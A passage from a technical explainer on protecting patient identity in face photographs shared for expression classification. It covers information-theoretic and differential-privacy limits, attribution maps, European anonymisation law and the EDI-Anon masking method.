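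Here, unlike with age groups, the clinic can do better by redrawing the images before releasing them. It could replace every mouth with one of two standard drawings, one smiling and one grimacing, which would preserve the expression and hide the lips. The image filter that Bertran and colleagues used to conceal smiles, with little harm to gender classification, can also redraw images.

Changing the features can also reduce pixel overlap. In *Facial Expression Recognition with Controlled Privacy Preservation and Feature Compensation*, Xu, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues (2024) split each image into low spatial frequencies, which carry broad shading, and high ones, which carry fine edges. They observed that identity lies mostly in the low frequencies and expression in the high ones, so they applied privacy protection to each part separately. On a standard set of videos, their system recognised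 78.84% of expressions with an identity leakage ratio of 2.01%.

Bonnar and colleagues found nearly the opposite in people. The students they tested distinguished happy from neutral faces mainly by coarser detail (5.6 to 11.25 cycles of light and dark across the face) and recognised identity mainly by finer detail (11.25 to 22.5 cycles). People and networks may use different cues, and a happy face is easier to spot from a distance than most other expressions, so a clinic should check the split on its own task before relying on it.

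### Zhao and colleagues' limit on accuracy

A laboratory is more likely to state its needs as an accuracy than in bits. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, prove a limit in those terms for a task with two labels and a secret with two values. The secret divides the photographs into two groups, 0 and 1, and the limit is

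accuracy₀ + accuracy₁ ≤ 2 − D/3 + advantage

Here accuracy₀ and accuracy₁ are the task classifier's accuracies in the two groups. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the mix of task labels differs between the groups, from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for completely different ones. If the secret is whether a picture shows Ana, the *advantage* is the share of Ana's pictures that the best possible attacker flags as hers minus the share of other people's pictures that the attacker wrongly flags as hers.

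Counts from Zhao and colleagues show how strict the limit is. In UTKFace, a public collection of 23,705 face images, one gender makes up 54.4% of the people aged 35 or under and 36.0% of those over 35. If the task is to classify gender and the secret is whether someone is over 35, D is only about 0.025. Even if the release hides age completely, the formula implies only that the error rates in the two age groups add up to at least 0.8%. A second theorem in the same paper raises this minimum to 1.2%.

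A stronger limit follows from one line of their proof. A classifier's error rate in a group is at least the gap between how often it predicts a label and how often that label is correct. If the release hides the group completely, the classifier must predict the label equally often in both groups. So

error₀ + error₁ ≥ difference in label rates − advantage

For UTKFace, the difference is 54.4% − 36.0%, so the two error rates must add up to at least 18.4%. A laboratory that wanted 95% accuracy in both age groups would have to give the attacker an advantage of at least 8.4 percentage points.

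To apply this limit to identity, the clinic has to consider one patient at a time. Suppose Ana is one of the eight patients and is under 40, as are three of the other seven. If nobody can tell from the release whether a picture shows Ana, a classifier's error rates for age group on her pictures and on everybody else's must add up to at least 1 − 3/7, or 57%. A classifier that always answers "under 40" reaches that minimum, since it is never wrong about Ana and is wrong about four of the other seven. If the task is to classify expression and Ana smiles as often as the others, the minimum is zero, so the limit allows perfect accuracy.

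This limit counts each group equally, however rare it is. Mutual information, as Zhao and colleagues point out, is close to zero when one group is very small. In a clinic of 1,000 patients, the mutual information for the question "is this Ana?" would be almost zero, but the limit would still show how much hiding her reduces the images' usefulness for classification. The attacker in the formula may use any classifier, so the clinic cannot simply insert the advantage that its own recogniser achieves, because a better recogniser might achieve a larger one.

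### Whether the unavoidable leak concerns identity

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* concerns the more ambitious aim of releasing only what the task requires. Even then, some leakage is acceptable, because the task label reveals whatever can be inferred from it. In the clinic of eight, someone who knows only the age group can guess the patient correctly one time in four. The paper's term for this is the *fundamental leakage* of the task, and it examines whether a useful release can avoid leaking more than this about any attribute a photograph might reveal.

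Under the paper's assumptions, a release that helps a classifier also helps an attacker infer some attribute beyond what the label reveals. Suppose the release raises a classifier's accuracy from 50%, the rate for guessing without it, to 90%, an improvement by a factor of 1.8. Then an attacker with both the release and the label can guess some attribute correctly at least 1.8 times as often as an attacker with only the label.

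The proof assumes that the number of possible photographs is finite and that the release is made from the photograph alone. It also assumes that any photograph could carry any label. This is plausible for expressions, because annotators disagree about what counts as a smile, and for age groups, because some people look younger than they are. This last assumption fails if the photograph determines the label, as it would if the clinic defined a smile by the height of the corners of the mouth. The clinic could then publish only the label, which would be fully useful and reveal nothing else.

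The attribute that leaks need not be identity. Suppose ten patients have ten photographs each, and the corners of the mouth turn up in half of each patient's photographs. The clinic releases only the word "up" or "down", which matches the annotators' expression label 90% of the time for every patient. This doubles the chance of picking out the exact photograph from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, which is more than enough to satisfy a simpler version of the theorem that leaves out the comparison with the label. But the chance of naming the patient is still 1 in 10. The attribute in the paper's own proof is similar, since it is essentially the exact photograph, with the more common photographs split into equally likely parts.

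The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that a release reveals only expression, but it allows a release that is useful for classifying expression and does not reveal who is pictured. In the paper's experiments on 13,143 face photographs, a network learned one of 12 attributes and an attacker tried to infer the others from its features. For every task, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute was larger than the network's gain on its own task. Training the network to hide the worst-affected attribute did not prevent this, because another attribute then leaked. The experiments did not test whether the attacker could infer names, but a smile classifier's features helped the attacker infer whether the dataset labelled a person as white, and a fixed trait like that narrows down who the person could be.

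### A diagnostic procedure

The clinic can begin with its labels, before it trains any model. It draws up a table with a row for each patient and a column for each task label, counts the photographs in each cell, and divides by the total to get the probabilities p(u,s). Then

I(U;S) = Σ p(u,s) log₂ [p(u,s) / (p(u) p(s))]

where the sum runs over all cells that are not empty. Bertran and colleagues approximate their limits from tables of this kind, and their sketch assumes that the correction I(U;S|X) is zero. That is reasonable for clear photographs.

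With few photographs per patient, the table will show a link that does not exist. If each patient has four photographs and smiles occur purely by chance, some patients will happen to smile in all four, and the formula will give about 0.22 bits on average instead of zero. To check whether a link is real, the clinic can repeatedly shuffle the expression labels among the photographs at random, recalculate each time, and see whether the real table gives a clearly higher figure than the shuffled ones.

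A high figure means part of the leak is inherent in the task. The clinic can then use broader categories, accept lower accuracy, or turn down the task. If the figure is close to that of the shuffled tables, the conflict lies in the pixels, and the next step is to find out where.

An *attribution map* gives each pixel a score for how strongly it affects a model's output. The clinic needs one map for a recogniser and one for an expression classifier, both made from the same photographs. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi, 2025) describes a method for recognisers, which output embeddings rather than names. The method feeds the network two photographs of one person and measures the similarity of their embeddings. It then works backwards through the network to find how much each internal response contributed to that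 similarity, and projects the positive contributions onto the image as a heat map.

They also use a formula for comparing maps that would suit the clinic. Scale each map so that its scores add up to 1, and call the results P and Q. Their overlap is

BC = Σ √(P(x) Q(x))

which is 0 if the maps have no pixels in common and 1 if they are identical. For simplicity, take four regions instead of pixels. Suppose the identity map gives 0.4 to the eyes, 0.3 to the nose, 0.2 to the mouth and 0.1 to the rest, and the expression map gives them 0.1, 0, 0.8 and 0.1. The overlap is 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. The separate terms are more useful than the total. Most of the overlap is in the mouth, while the nose contributes nothing, so the clinic could hide the nose at little cost to the task.

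Published results give some support for starting with the nose. Across nine recognisers and 1,000 people, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the nose made up 18.9% to 29.7% of the most important area. *VOIDFace* (2025) tested a recogniser on separate patches of the face and found that the nose was the most accurate patch on its own and that removing it reduced accuracy the most. Yet the studies in *Facial Expression Analysis under Partial Occlusion* found that covering the nose made little difference to recognising any of six basic emotions.

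However, a mask based on a single averaged map may miss what identifies a particular patient. For the nine recognisers, maps from two photographs of the same person overlapped by 0.32 to 0.57, compared with 0.04 to 0.13 for different people. Expression maps vary too. In *Deep-Emotion* (2019), nearly the whole face mattered for classifying one neutral picture, since a change anywhere could have turned it into another expression. The clinic should make separate maps for each expression and check how much they differ between patients.

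A map also shows only what one model uses, and another model may find information elsewhere. The clinic therefore has to check the maps by masking one region at a time and recording both accuracies. Borsukiewicz and colleagues checked their maps by covering the 1% of pixels ranked highest. The similarity between two photographs of the same person fell by 0.115, compared with 0.029 when they covered random positions, and the effect also appeared with other recognisers. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) reports a check on a sample face for a network that scores happiness. Covering the mouth lowered the score considerably, while covering the eyes sometimes raised it. The experimenters filled the covered areas with skin colour because the sharp edges of a black patch can themselves disturb a network.

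Hiding one region at a time misses redundant features, such as the eyes and brows discussed earlier. *VOIDFace* found that removing either eye usually did not make recognition worse, presumably because the other eye was still visible. *End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features*, which covers both eyes together, found that they mattered more than the nose. Also testing each region on its own helps to find these redundant features. *A deep neural network model of the primate superior colliculus* uses both approaches on a network that recognises emotions, covering parts of the face with a grey patch and, in a separate test, revealing parts through random holes. Even a small part of the face can reveal a lot about identity. In *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026), the best system for people wearing masks used only the area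 around the eyes. It scored a pair of pictures of the same person higher than a pair of different people about 92% of the time.

In this invented example, a clinic's models classify 90% of expressions correctly and identify 95% of patients from unmasked photographs. The results might look like this:

| Region | Expression correct, region hidden | Expression correct, only region shown | Patient identified, region hidden | Patient identified, only region shown |
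|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 62% | 87% | 94% | 30% |
| Nose | 90% | 51% | 85% | 45% |
| Left eye | 89% | 58% | 95% | 40% |
| Wall behind patient | 90% | 50% | 95% | 20% |

The clinic can hide the nose and the wall, because they help to identify patients and do almost nothing for the task. The left eye alone identifies 40% of patients, even though hiding it barely affects identification, so the clinic should test the two eyes as a pair. The mouth is harder to decide on because the task depends on it, but it identifies 30% of patients on its own, although hiding it also barely affects identification. If the label table showed no link between expression and identity, the clinic can try smaller features within the mouth or a filter that redraws it. In either case, it should retrain both models on the masked pictures before trusting the percentages, since a model that was never trained on faces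 without noses may fail only because the pictures differ from its training data.

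## Setting the privacy budget

Once the clinic knows which parts of its photographs help to identify patients, it has to decide how much identification it will accept. It could write the limit as "1 bit", "1% of patients recognised" or "ε = 5". These restrict different things, and a release can satisfy one while failing another badly.

### What each unit promises

| Unit | What the owner limits | Whom the promise covers | Which attacker it covers |
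|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of leakage | Average drop in uncertainty about identity | The patients as a group | Any |
| Re-identification rate | Share of images matched to the right person | The patients as a group | The recogniser and gallery in the test |
| Similarity score | How alike a recogniser finds the original and the release | Each photograph | One recogniser |
| Share of pixels revealed | How much of the picture remains | Nobody | None |
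| ε of differential privacy | How strongly a release can favour one person over another | Each person | Any |

A budget in bits holds against any attacker, but only if the owner can measure the leakage. In practice the owner trains a recogniser and estimates the leakage from its outputs, so the estimate will be too low if the recogniser misses a clue to identity. Bertran and colleagues list this reliance on an adversary as a limitation of their method.

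The re-identification rate is easier to explain to a patient. In *Explainability-Driven Incremental Image Anonymization*, Haffar, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) prefer it to settings such as block size or blur width, which don't by themselves show how well identity is protected. The pixel blocks and blur proposed in earlier work barely reduced recognition on their 1024 × 1024 faces. They set a re-identification limit of 1% for their own method, which is more than twice the 0.42% success rate of random guessing among the 240 people in their dataset.

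Images with a low recognition rate can still contain a lot of information about identity. If a recogniser identifies the right patient out of 1,000 only 1% of the time, the leakage could be between 0.02 and 3.3 bits. At the upper end, every released image narrows the search to 100 people, and an attacker who also knows the patient's age and employer might be able to identify them. *Log-rank privacy*, from *Deep Private-Feature Extraction* (2018), is an attempt to connect these units. It can be interpreted in terms of entropy, classification error and the size of the crowd in which a person hides.

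Similarity scores transfer poorly from one recogniser to another. *IdentityDP* (Wen, Song and colleagues, 2021) measured the distance between original and altered faces with FaceNet, then used Microsoft's face service to check whether the two showed the same person. DeepPrivacy, a system that replaces the whole face, had an average distance of 1.09, and the service classed 96.1% of its faces as a different person. A heavy blur had a slightly larger distance, 1.11, but only 66.9% of blurred faces were classed that way. An owner who required a distance of at least 1.10 would have accepted the blur and rejected DeepPrivacy.

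A pixel count is a simple privacy budget, and some methods keep only the K most useful pixels. A small K does not guarantee privacy, however, because Pangelinan and colleagues matched mugshots of only 196 pixels (14 × 14).

### Converting bits into a recogniser's success rate

Fano's inequality gives the highest success rate that a given leakage allows. Imagine that an attacker sees the release Z and guesses a name, and a helper then supplies whatever the attacker still lacks. The helper first says whether the guess was right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it was wrong, the helper picks out the right person from the other N − 1, which takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The uncertainty that remained after the release can't be more than the helper supplies on average:

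H(S|Z) ≤ h(p) + (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

Here p is the attacker's success rate and h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p. If all N people are equally likely and the leakage is at most k, the left-hand side is at least log₂ N − k. Rounding h(p) up to 1 and N − 1 up to N gives a simpler limit:

p ≤ (k + 1) / log₂ N

For 1,000 patients and a budget of 1 bit, a recogniser is right at most about 20% of the time (2/9.97). Solving the full inequality lowers this limit to 16.5%. No lower limit is possible, because a release consisting only of a name, correct 16.5% of the time and otherwise that of a random other patient, would leak exactly 1 bit.

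The simpler formula is useless for small budgets, because it allows a success rate of 10% even when nothing leaks. For a budget of 0.1 bits, the full inequality gives a limit of 2.9%. To ensure that no recogniser is right more than 1% of the time, the clinic would need a budget of 0.02 bits, far below the 1 bit that sounded strict. The size of the pool also matters, since with only ten patients, a budget of 1 bit could let an attacker be right 58% of the time.

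### How an average hides an exposed patient

The success rate in Fano's inequality is an average over all photographs. These three releases each leak about 1 bit in a clinic of 1,000 equally likely patients:

| Release | Right name, on average | Right name, for the most exposed photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two groups of 500 the patient belongs to | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One photograph in ten untouched, the rest blank | 10.1% | 100% |
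| A name that is right 16.5% of the time | 16.5% | 16.5% |

The untouched photographs do better on average than Fano's limit requires, but if each patient has one photograph, a tenth of patients have no protection. With five photographs each, 41% of patients would have at least one published in full.

This is the random publication that reaches Bertran and colleagues' upper bound on lost task information. It meets the budget, so meeting the budget does not measure the risk to any one patient.

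Wen, Song and colleagues describe an older method, k-same, that limits the risk to each person. It replaces each face with the average of the k most similar faces, so the chance of recognizing someone is at most one in k. This limit depends on each person appearing only once in the dataset, but a clinic that photographs its patients at every visit would have multiple images of returning patients.

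### What differential privacy limits

*Differential privacy* limits the worst case instead of the average. In the version that suits single photographs, *local* differential privacy, a randomised method M has to satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ R]

for any two photographs x and x′ and any set R of possible releases. Anything the method might publish from Ana's photograph, it must also be fairly likely to publish from Ben's. Seeing the release can therefore change the odds of Ana against Ben by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0 the release reveals nothing, and a larger ε allows more.

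For N equally likely people, the chance of naming the right one from a single release is then at most e^ε / (e^ε + N − 1). With 1,000 patients, this gives:

| ε | Highest possible chance of the right name |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 12.9% |
| 6 | 28.8% |
| 10 | 95.7% |
| 15 | 99.97% |

These limits apply to every release of every patient, so publishing one photograph in ten untouched would break them at any ε.

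A method with budget ε leaks at most 1.44ε bits. Above about ε = 6.9, this limit exceeds the 9.97 bits needed to identify a patient, so it guarantees nothing. The reverse conversion isn't possible, because a release can leak few bits without satisfying any ε. For example, a release that gives only the patient's group of 500 leaks 1 bit and hardly helps anyone guess a name, but no ε covers it because it rules out the other 500 patients with certainty. A release that names a patient and is right 16.5% of the time helps an attacker far more, yet it satisfies ε = 5.3. Differential privacy therefore isn't simply a stricter version of a budget in bits.

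Most work on differential privacy concerns whole datasets. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a differentially private output would be roughly the same whether or not any one person's data had been included. A clinic could use differential privacy to train a generator and publish invented faces, and nobody could tell from them whether Ana had been a patient. But if the laboratory needs real photographs, the release starts from a picture of Ana. *DP-Image* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker on a database never gets the original data, while sharing a picture exposes the original to some extent.

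Ponomareva and colleagues call ε values below 10 reasonable and values below 1 strong, but their advice is for synthetic data, where an attacker usually sees only one output made from many people's records. It may not suit a single photograph, for which an ε of 10 allows an attacker to be right 95.7% of the time.

### Adding noise to pixels or to the embedding

DP-Pix, by the computer scientist Liyue Fan, applies differential privacy to the picture itself. It divides the image into blocks of b × b pixels, replaces each block with its average, and adds random noise to each average. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest difference between two *neighbouring* images, which Fan defined as images that differ in at most m pixels. One pixel can change by 255 grey levels, so the noise has a scale of

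255m / (b²ε)

For a 112 × 112 face with 16 × 16 blocks, m = 16 and ε = 0.5, the noise scale is about 32 grey levels, which leaves a rough picture. But photographs of two different people differ in far more than 16 pixels. Covering all 12,544 pixels at the same ε would require a scale of almost 25,000 grey levels, about 98 times the range from black to white. If the scale stays at 32, the worst-case budget for two images that differ in every pixel is ε = 392 instead of 0.5.

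Haffar and colleagues object to the small neighbourhood on these grounds. Fan's 16 pixels made up 0.16% of a 10,000-pixel face image but only 0.0015% of the larger images Haffar and colleagues used, which in their view gives no meaningful guarantee. When they set m to the whole image, the output was random pixels at every ε they tried, even extremely large ones.

DP-Pix still hid identities well in experiments. DP-Pix and a smoothed version, DP-Blur, gave the best protection of the conventional methods tested, and DP-Blur reduced the re-identification rate to 1%. But with ε below 1, classifying age, gender and race from the images was little better than guessing. In DP-Pix, ε works as a noise setting, and the owner has to test the images to find out how private they are.

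IdentityDP uses one network to turn a face into an identity embedding and another to record everything else, including pose, expression, lighting and background. It adds noise of scale Δ/ε to each number in the embedding, where Δ is the largest total difference between the embeddings of any two test faces. A generator then draws a new face from the noisy embedding and the unaltered record. As Wen, Song and colleagues raised ε from 1.1 to 800, the share of faces that Microsoft's service classified as a different person fell from 91.5% to 1.1%. They recommend an ε between 5 and 15. In their comparisons they used 6, and the service classified 90.8% of faces as a different person.

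The recommended range is based on experience with the images rather than a calculation of risk. In a pool of 1,000 people, the formal limit on the chance of identifying a patient rises from 12.9% at ε = 5 to near certainty at ε = 15, so much of the range guarantees patients very little privacy. Real recognisers may identify patients far less often than the limit allows, but any claim of protection then depends on tests of those recognisers.

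The proof also has a gap. Wen, Song and colleagues argue that the guarantee extends to the finished picture because later processing of the noisy embedding cannot weaken it. As Liu and colleagues point out, that rule holds only if the later steps don't use the original data. IdentityDP's generator uses the original data through the unaltered record, and the finished faces keep distinctive hairstyles, beards and glasses. The guarantee therefore covers the embedding but not the picture, which may be why the service still matched 8.5% of faces to their originals at the strictest setting.

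### Choosing the figure

The clinic can start by listing who might try to identify its patients. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, gives examples such as rogue employees, friends and neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and cybercriminals. Not all of them matter in every case, but the draft warns against dismissing anyone merely because they seem to have no motive.

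Each attacker has a different gallery. A laboratory worker who recognises the clinic's car park might have ten acquaintances in mind, a thief with the patient list has 1,000 candidates, and a company that collects faces from the web has millions. The *chance rate* is the success rate of someone who guesses without looking at the release. It is 10% with ten equally likely acquaintances and 0.1% with 1,000 equally likely patients. When some patients appear more often than others, the chance rate is the largest share of the photographs that any one patient has. If 5% of them show Ana, always answering "Ana" is right 5% of the time. A re-identification rate of 5% would therefore be no evidence of a leak in Ana's case, but it would be a serious leak with 1,000 equally likely patients.

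Next, the clinic makes masks of several strengths and measures utility and leakage for each. The figures below are invented, for 1,000 patients:

| Mask | Expression correct | Patient identified, all patients | Patient identified, worst-protected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Light | 89% | 20% | 90% |
| Medium | 86% | 2% | 15% |
| Strong | 84% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Very strong | 70% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

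The strong mask lowers the rate for the worst-protected patients from 15% with the medium mask to 3%, which is a good reason to choose it. An owner who looked only at the average would probably choose the medium mask, since the strong one lowers the average rate by only half a point and reduces accuracy by two points. The very strong mask reduces accuracy by another 14 points for a much smaller gain. When each patient has only a few photographs, some may fall into the worst tenth by luck, so the clinic should identify that group on one set of photographs and measure its rate on another.

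The budget has to cover every photograph of the same patient because, as Liu and colleagues note, the budgets of successive releases add up under differential privacy. Five photographs at ε = 1 each have a total budget of 5, which raises the highest possible chance of correctly naming the patient from 0.27% for one photograph to 12.9%. At IdentityDP's setting of 6, five photographs have a total of 30, which guarantees no meaningful privacy. Budgets for photographs of different patients do not add up.

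Five releases that each leak 1 bit leak at most 5 bits in total if the patient is the only thing connecting them, and Fano's limit then rises from 16.5% to 60%. If something else also connects them, the total can exceed the sum of the individual leaks, as with the mirrored scar and the sign on the wall, neither of which leaked anything alone.

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting all of a person's data as one unit, rather than each record separately. The clinic would therefore set a total budget for each patient and divide it among that patient's photographs. With a total of ε = 1, five photographs get 0.2 each. If the clinic expects to share more next year, it has to reserve part of the total, because it can't recall what it has already released.

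### The legal test of identifiability

European law sets its limit in words. In case C-413/23 P, the Court of Justice (2025) considered comments from shareholders and creditors that an EU agency for failing banks had passed to the consultancy Deloitte. The agency had *pseudonymised* the comments, meaning that Deloitte could not link them to names without information that the agency kept. The court ruled that such data are not always personal data for everyone. Depending on the circumstances, the party that holds the linking information may be able to identify people when the recipient cannot.

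The EDPB's draft applies this reasoning to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Masked photographs could be personal data for the clinic, which has the originals, but anonymous for the laboratory. To be anonymous, the likelihood that the laboratory could identify a patient must be "insignificant", though not necessarily zero. The draft gives no percentage, so no number of bits or value of ε is certain to meet this standard.

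The draft restricts how a clinic may set its budget. A dataset counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it, which rules out publishing one photograph in ten untouched and could rule out the medium mask above. The images are personal data for the laboratory too if it is likely to pass them to somebody who may be able to identify the patients. A contract that forbids identification can support technical protection but doesn't replace it. The draft recommends repeating the assessment from time to time because recognition improves and more reference photographs become available.

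If the laboratory builds the classifier on the clinic's behalf, the images remain personal data however well the mask stops the laboratory from identifying patients, because the clinic's ability to identify them counts for both. The laboratory's own ability is assessed separately only if the laboratory decides for itself why and how to use the images. The EDPB gives a similar example of a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute.

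The wording of the EDPB's draft guidelines may still change, as the consultation was open until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). American health privacy rules use a similar phrase for one of their two routes to de-identification. In *Explaining de-identification*, Rijo (2026) describes one route as a checklist that requires the removal of full-face photographs, and the other as a statistical expert documenting that the risk is "very small". The second looks more suitable for masked faces, but again the expert has to decide what "very small" means in numbers.

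### Who should decide

A looser budget benefits the clinic and the laboratory but increases the risk to patients. European law at least requires the clinic to tell patients that the laboratory will receive their images, even if the laboratory could never recognise anyone. The Court of Justice held that the duty to inform people depends on whether the party collecting the data could identify them when it collected the data.

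Patients could say what they are willing to reveal, but asking them to choose an ε would be pointless. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) presents a system in which the user sets the most specific inference to allow, such as the city where a photograph was taken but not the street. A model that handles both images and text finds the clues that reveal more, the user accepts or rejects each proposed edit, and the system checks the result for remaining clues.

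In a study with 25 participants, people preferred the protected picture in 106 of 150 responses and rated their control over the edits at 5.62 out of 7 on average. Thirteen rated their willingness to use the system at 6 or higher out of 7. These results are encouraging about the form of the question, but they are weak evidence for a clinic because six of the eight examples concerned location, only one concerned a face, and the participants were not patients whose pictures somebody else wanted to share. VeilLens also does not track what a person has already revealed, which Jin and colleagues leave to future work.

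If patients could choose their own settings, their choices might identify them. Suppose three of the 1,000 patients ask for a stronger mask. Anyone who knows who asked can then narrow a strongly masked photograph to three candidates, fewer than if those patients had accepted the ordinary mask. The clinic can avoid this by giving everyone the strictest protection any patient requests, or by leaving those three patients' photographs out of the release.

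## Masking the pixels that reveal identity

Once the clinic has set a limit, such as 1% of photographs re-identified, it can start building masks. The simplest masks hide the same part of every face, regardless of differences between patients. They are a baseline for methods that choose which pixels to hide in each photograph.

### Covering the eyes, the mouth or the whole face

Haffar and colleagues drew black shapes over the eyes and mouths of celebrities to imitate sunglasses and surgical masks. Covering the mouth did the least to stop their recogniser of all the methods they tried. Covering the eyes worked better, but not as well as most other methods, and covering both added little. The double mask slightly reduced the accuracy of the age and sex classifiers. It reduced the race classifier's accuracy somewhat more, which they attributed to the importance of eye shape in recognising Asian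 faces.

A bigger eye mask does not guarantee anonymity either. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) placed a black strip 140 pixels high across pictures 224 pixels high. Most recognisers then picked the right person out of 1,000 less than 30% of the time, but one they had retrained on masked faces did better.

Blacking out the whole face would hide the expression as well as the identity. A network called CIAGAN instead replaces the face with an invented one. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, CIAGAN was one of three methods out of 12 for which recognisers failed to match at least 93% of faces to their originals. But an expression classifier's outputs before and after the replacement agreed only to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, so CIAGAN would not suit a laboratory that sorts faces by expression.

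### How EDI-Anon chooses pixels

Haffar and colleagues' own method, EDI-Anon (Explainability-Driven Incremental Anonymization), distorts the pixels that a recogniser relies on most, a little at a time. It has five steps:

1. Train a recogniser on the original photographs.
2. Run it on the current version of every photograph and calculate the re-identification rate. Stop if the rate is below the owner's threshold.
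3. For each photograph that the recogniser still names correctly, find the second most likely person and calculate how strongly each pixel affects the choice between the two.
4. Select the pixels with the strongest effect, for example the top 10%.
5. Distort those pixels slightly, save the result in place of the old version, and return to step 2.

Suppose the recogniser gives a photograph of Ana a 70% probability of being Ana and a 20% probability of being Chloe. Chloe is then the target t, because mistaking Ana for Chloe is the easiest mistake to cause. The loss L(x,t) is a number that falls as the recogniser becomes more confident that photograph x shows t. The importance of pixel i is the size of its gradient:

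|∂L(x,t) / ∂xᵢ|

A pixel's score measures how quickly the loss changes when the pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. A pixel in Ana's eyebrow scores highly if a tiny change there would make Chloe much more or less likely.

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, but blurring or blacking out a pixel can change it a lot. The ranking of pixels may therefore be wrong after each round of distortion, so EDI-Anon recalculates it on every pass. It stops distorting a photograph as soon as the recogniser misidentifies the person. As a result, faces that are easy to hide receive little distortion, whereas a uniform blur has to be strong enough to hide the most recognisable faces in the collection.

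### Results on 240 celebrities

Haffar, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) collected the photographs for *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set*. There are 5,246 pictures of 240 celebrities, labelled by identity, age, sex and race. The age task has two classes, split at 50, and the race task has four. To measure utility, Haffar and colleagues trained one classifier for each task on original photographs and ran it on the masked ones. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. On the originals, the scores were 97.9% for age, 98.8% for sex and 97.3% for race.

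The 1% threshold was chosen to match the lowest re-identification rate of any conventional method. All five versions of EDI-Anon reached it. The rate fell steeply in the first few passes, and most of the processing went into lowering it from 10% to 1%.

Pixelation and blur applied evenly to the whole picture also hid identity when the blocks were more than 20 pixels wide or the blur kernel was above 40. But they removed the wrinkles that distinguish older faces, so the age classifier mistook old people for young ones. They also obscured the shapes of eyes, lips and noses, which made the race classifier less accurate. It still did better on Black faces after blurring, because blur leaves skin tone and the outline of the face largely intact.

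At equal re-identification rates, EDI-Anon more than doubled the average utility of pixelation, DP-Pix and DP-Blur. The gain was small against ordinary blur and fixed masks over the eyes and mouth, because these methods had removed less identity and so done less damage. The doubling may somewhat overstate EDI-Anon's advantage, since Haffar and colleagues compared it with each conventional method at the setting that gave the lowest re-identification rate. DP-Pix and DP-Blur had such low utility at those settings that twice their score can still be modest.

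They also compared EDI-Anon with DeepPrivacy2, which replaces the person in the picture with an invented one. With DeepPrivacy2, the re-identification rate was 16.3%, average utility was 73.9%, and each image took 2.29 seconds. The table gives EDI-Anon's results with its threshold relaxed to 16%, and the running times for its longest runs.

| Distortion | Average utility at about 16% re-identified | Passes in longest run | Seconds per image | Seconds per image, conventional version |
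|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 82.5% | 13 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Blur | 83.8% | 16 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| DP-Pix | 79.2% | 7 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| DP-Blur | 82.6% | 8 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Black discs | 81.0% | 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

All five beat DeepPrivacy2 by at least five points, but the comparison favours EDI-Anon, which adjusted its images until this particular recogniser failed, while DeepPrivacy2 had no access to it. A fair comparison would score both with a recogniser that neither had used.

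The best result in the table is about 14 points below the 98% average on the original photographs. Training new classifiers on the masked pictures might recover part of that loss.

### Choosing the pixel share, the step size and the distortion

An owner using EDI-Anon chooses three settings besides the threshold. The first is the share of pixels to distort on each pass. Haffar and colleagues tried 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Larger shares needed fewer passes but lowered utility in all three tasks. The number of passes fell less than the increase in pixels would suggest, probably because the extra pixels contributed little to recognition. Those pixels still affected the age, sex and race classifiers.

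The second setting is the strength of each distortion. With DP-Blur's strictest noise setting, utility collapsed on the first pass and hardly changed afterwards, because that pass had already turned the selected pixels into nearly random noise. Weaker steps took longer and preserved more.

The extra time matters little for a clinic. Processing 5,246 photographs at 0.7 seconds each takes about an hour, and Haffar and colleagues trained the recogniser in another three hours and 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card. It is therefore sensible to start with a small share and a weak step. The clinic can also keep the results of every pass and decide afterwards which to release, whereas with ordinary blur it would have to start again for each strength.

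The choice of distortion depends more on the task. Blur gave the highest average utility in the table, but a clinic that wants to classify age has reason to avoid anything that smooths skin. Noise and black discs did the most harm to race classification, but black discs delete the pixels beneath them, while blurred pixels still contain a trace of the original. That matters because Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022), in *Fantômas*, at least partly reversed 11 of the 15 face anonymisation methods they tested. Haffar and colleagues left testing EDI-Anon against such attacks to future work.

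The share of pixels selected is a poor guide to how much of the face is hidden when a disc is drawn over each one. Haffar and colleagues selected 1% of pixels per pass, about 10,500 in a 1024 × 1024 picture, and drew a disc with a radius of 25 pixels over each. One disc covers almost 2,000 pixels. The discs overlap and hide a small patch if the selected pixels are close together, but a single pass could black out most of the face if they are scattered.

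### The recogniser that guides the mask also scores it

The main weakness of EDI-Anon is that it uses the same recogniser to select the pixels and to determine when to stop masking. The result shows only that this one network no longer identifies the person correctly, and identifying information may remain in the image.

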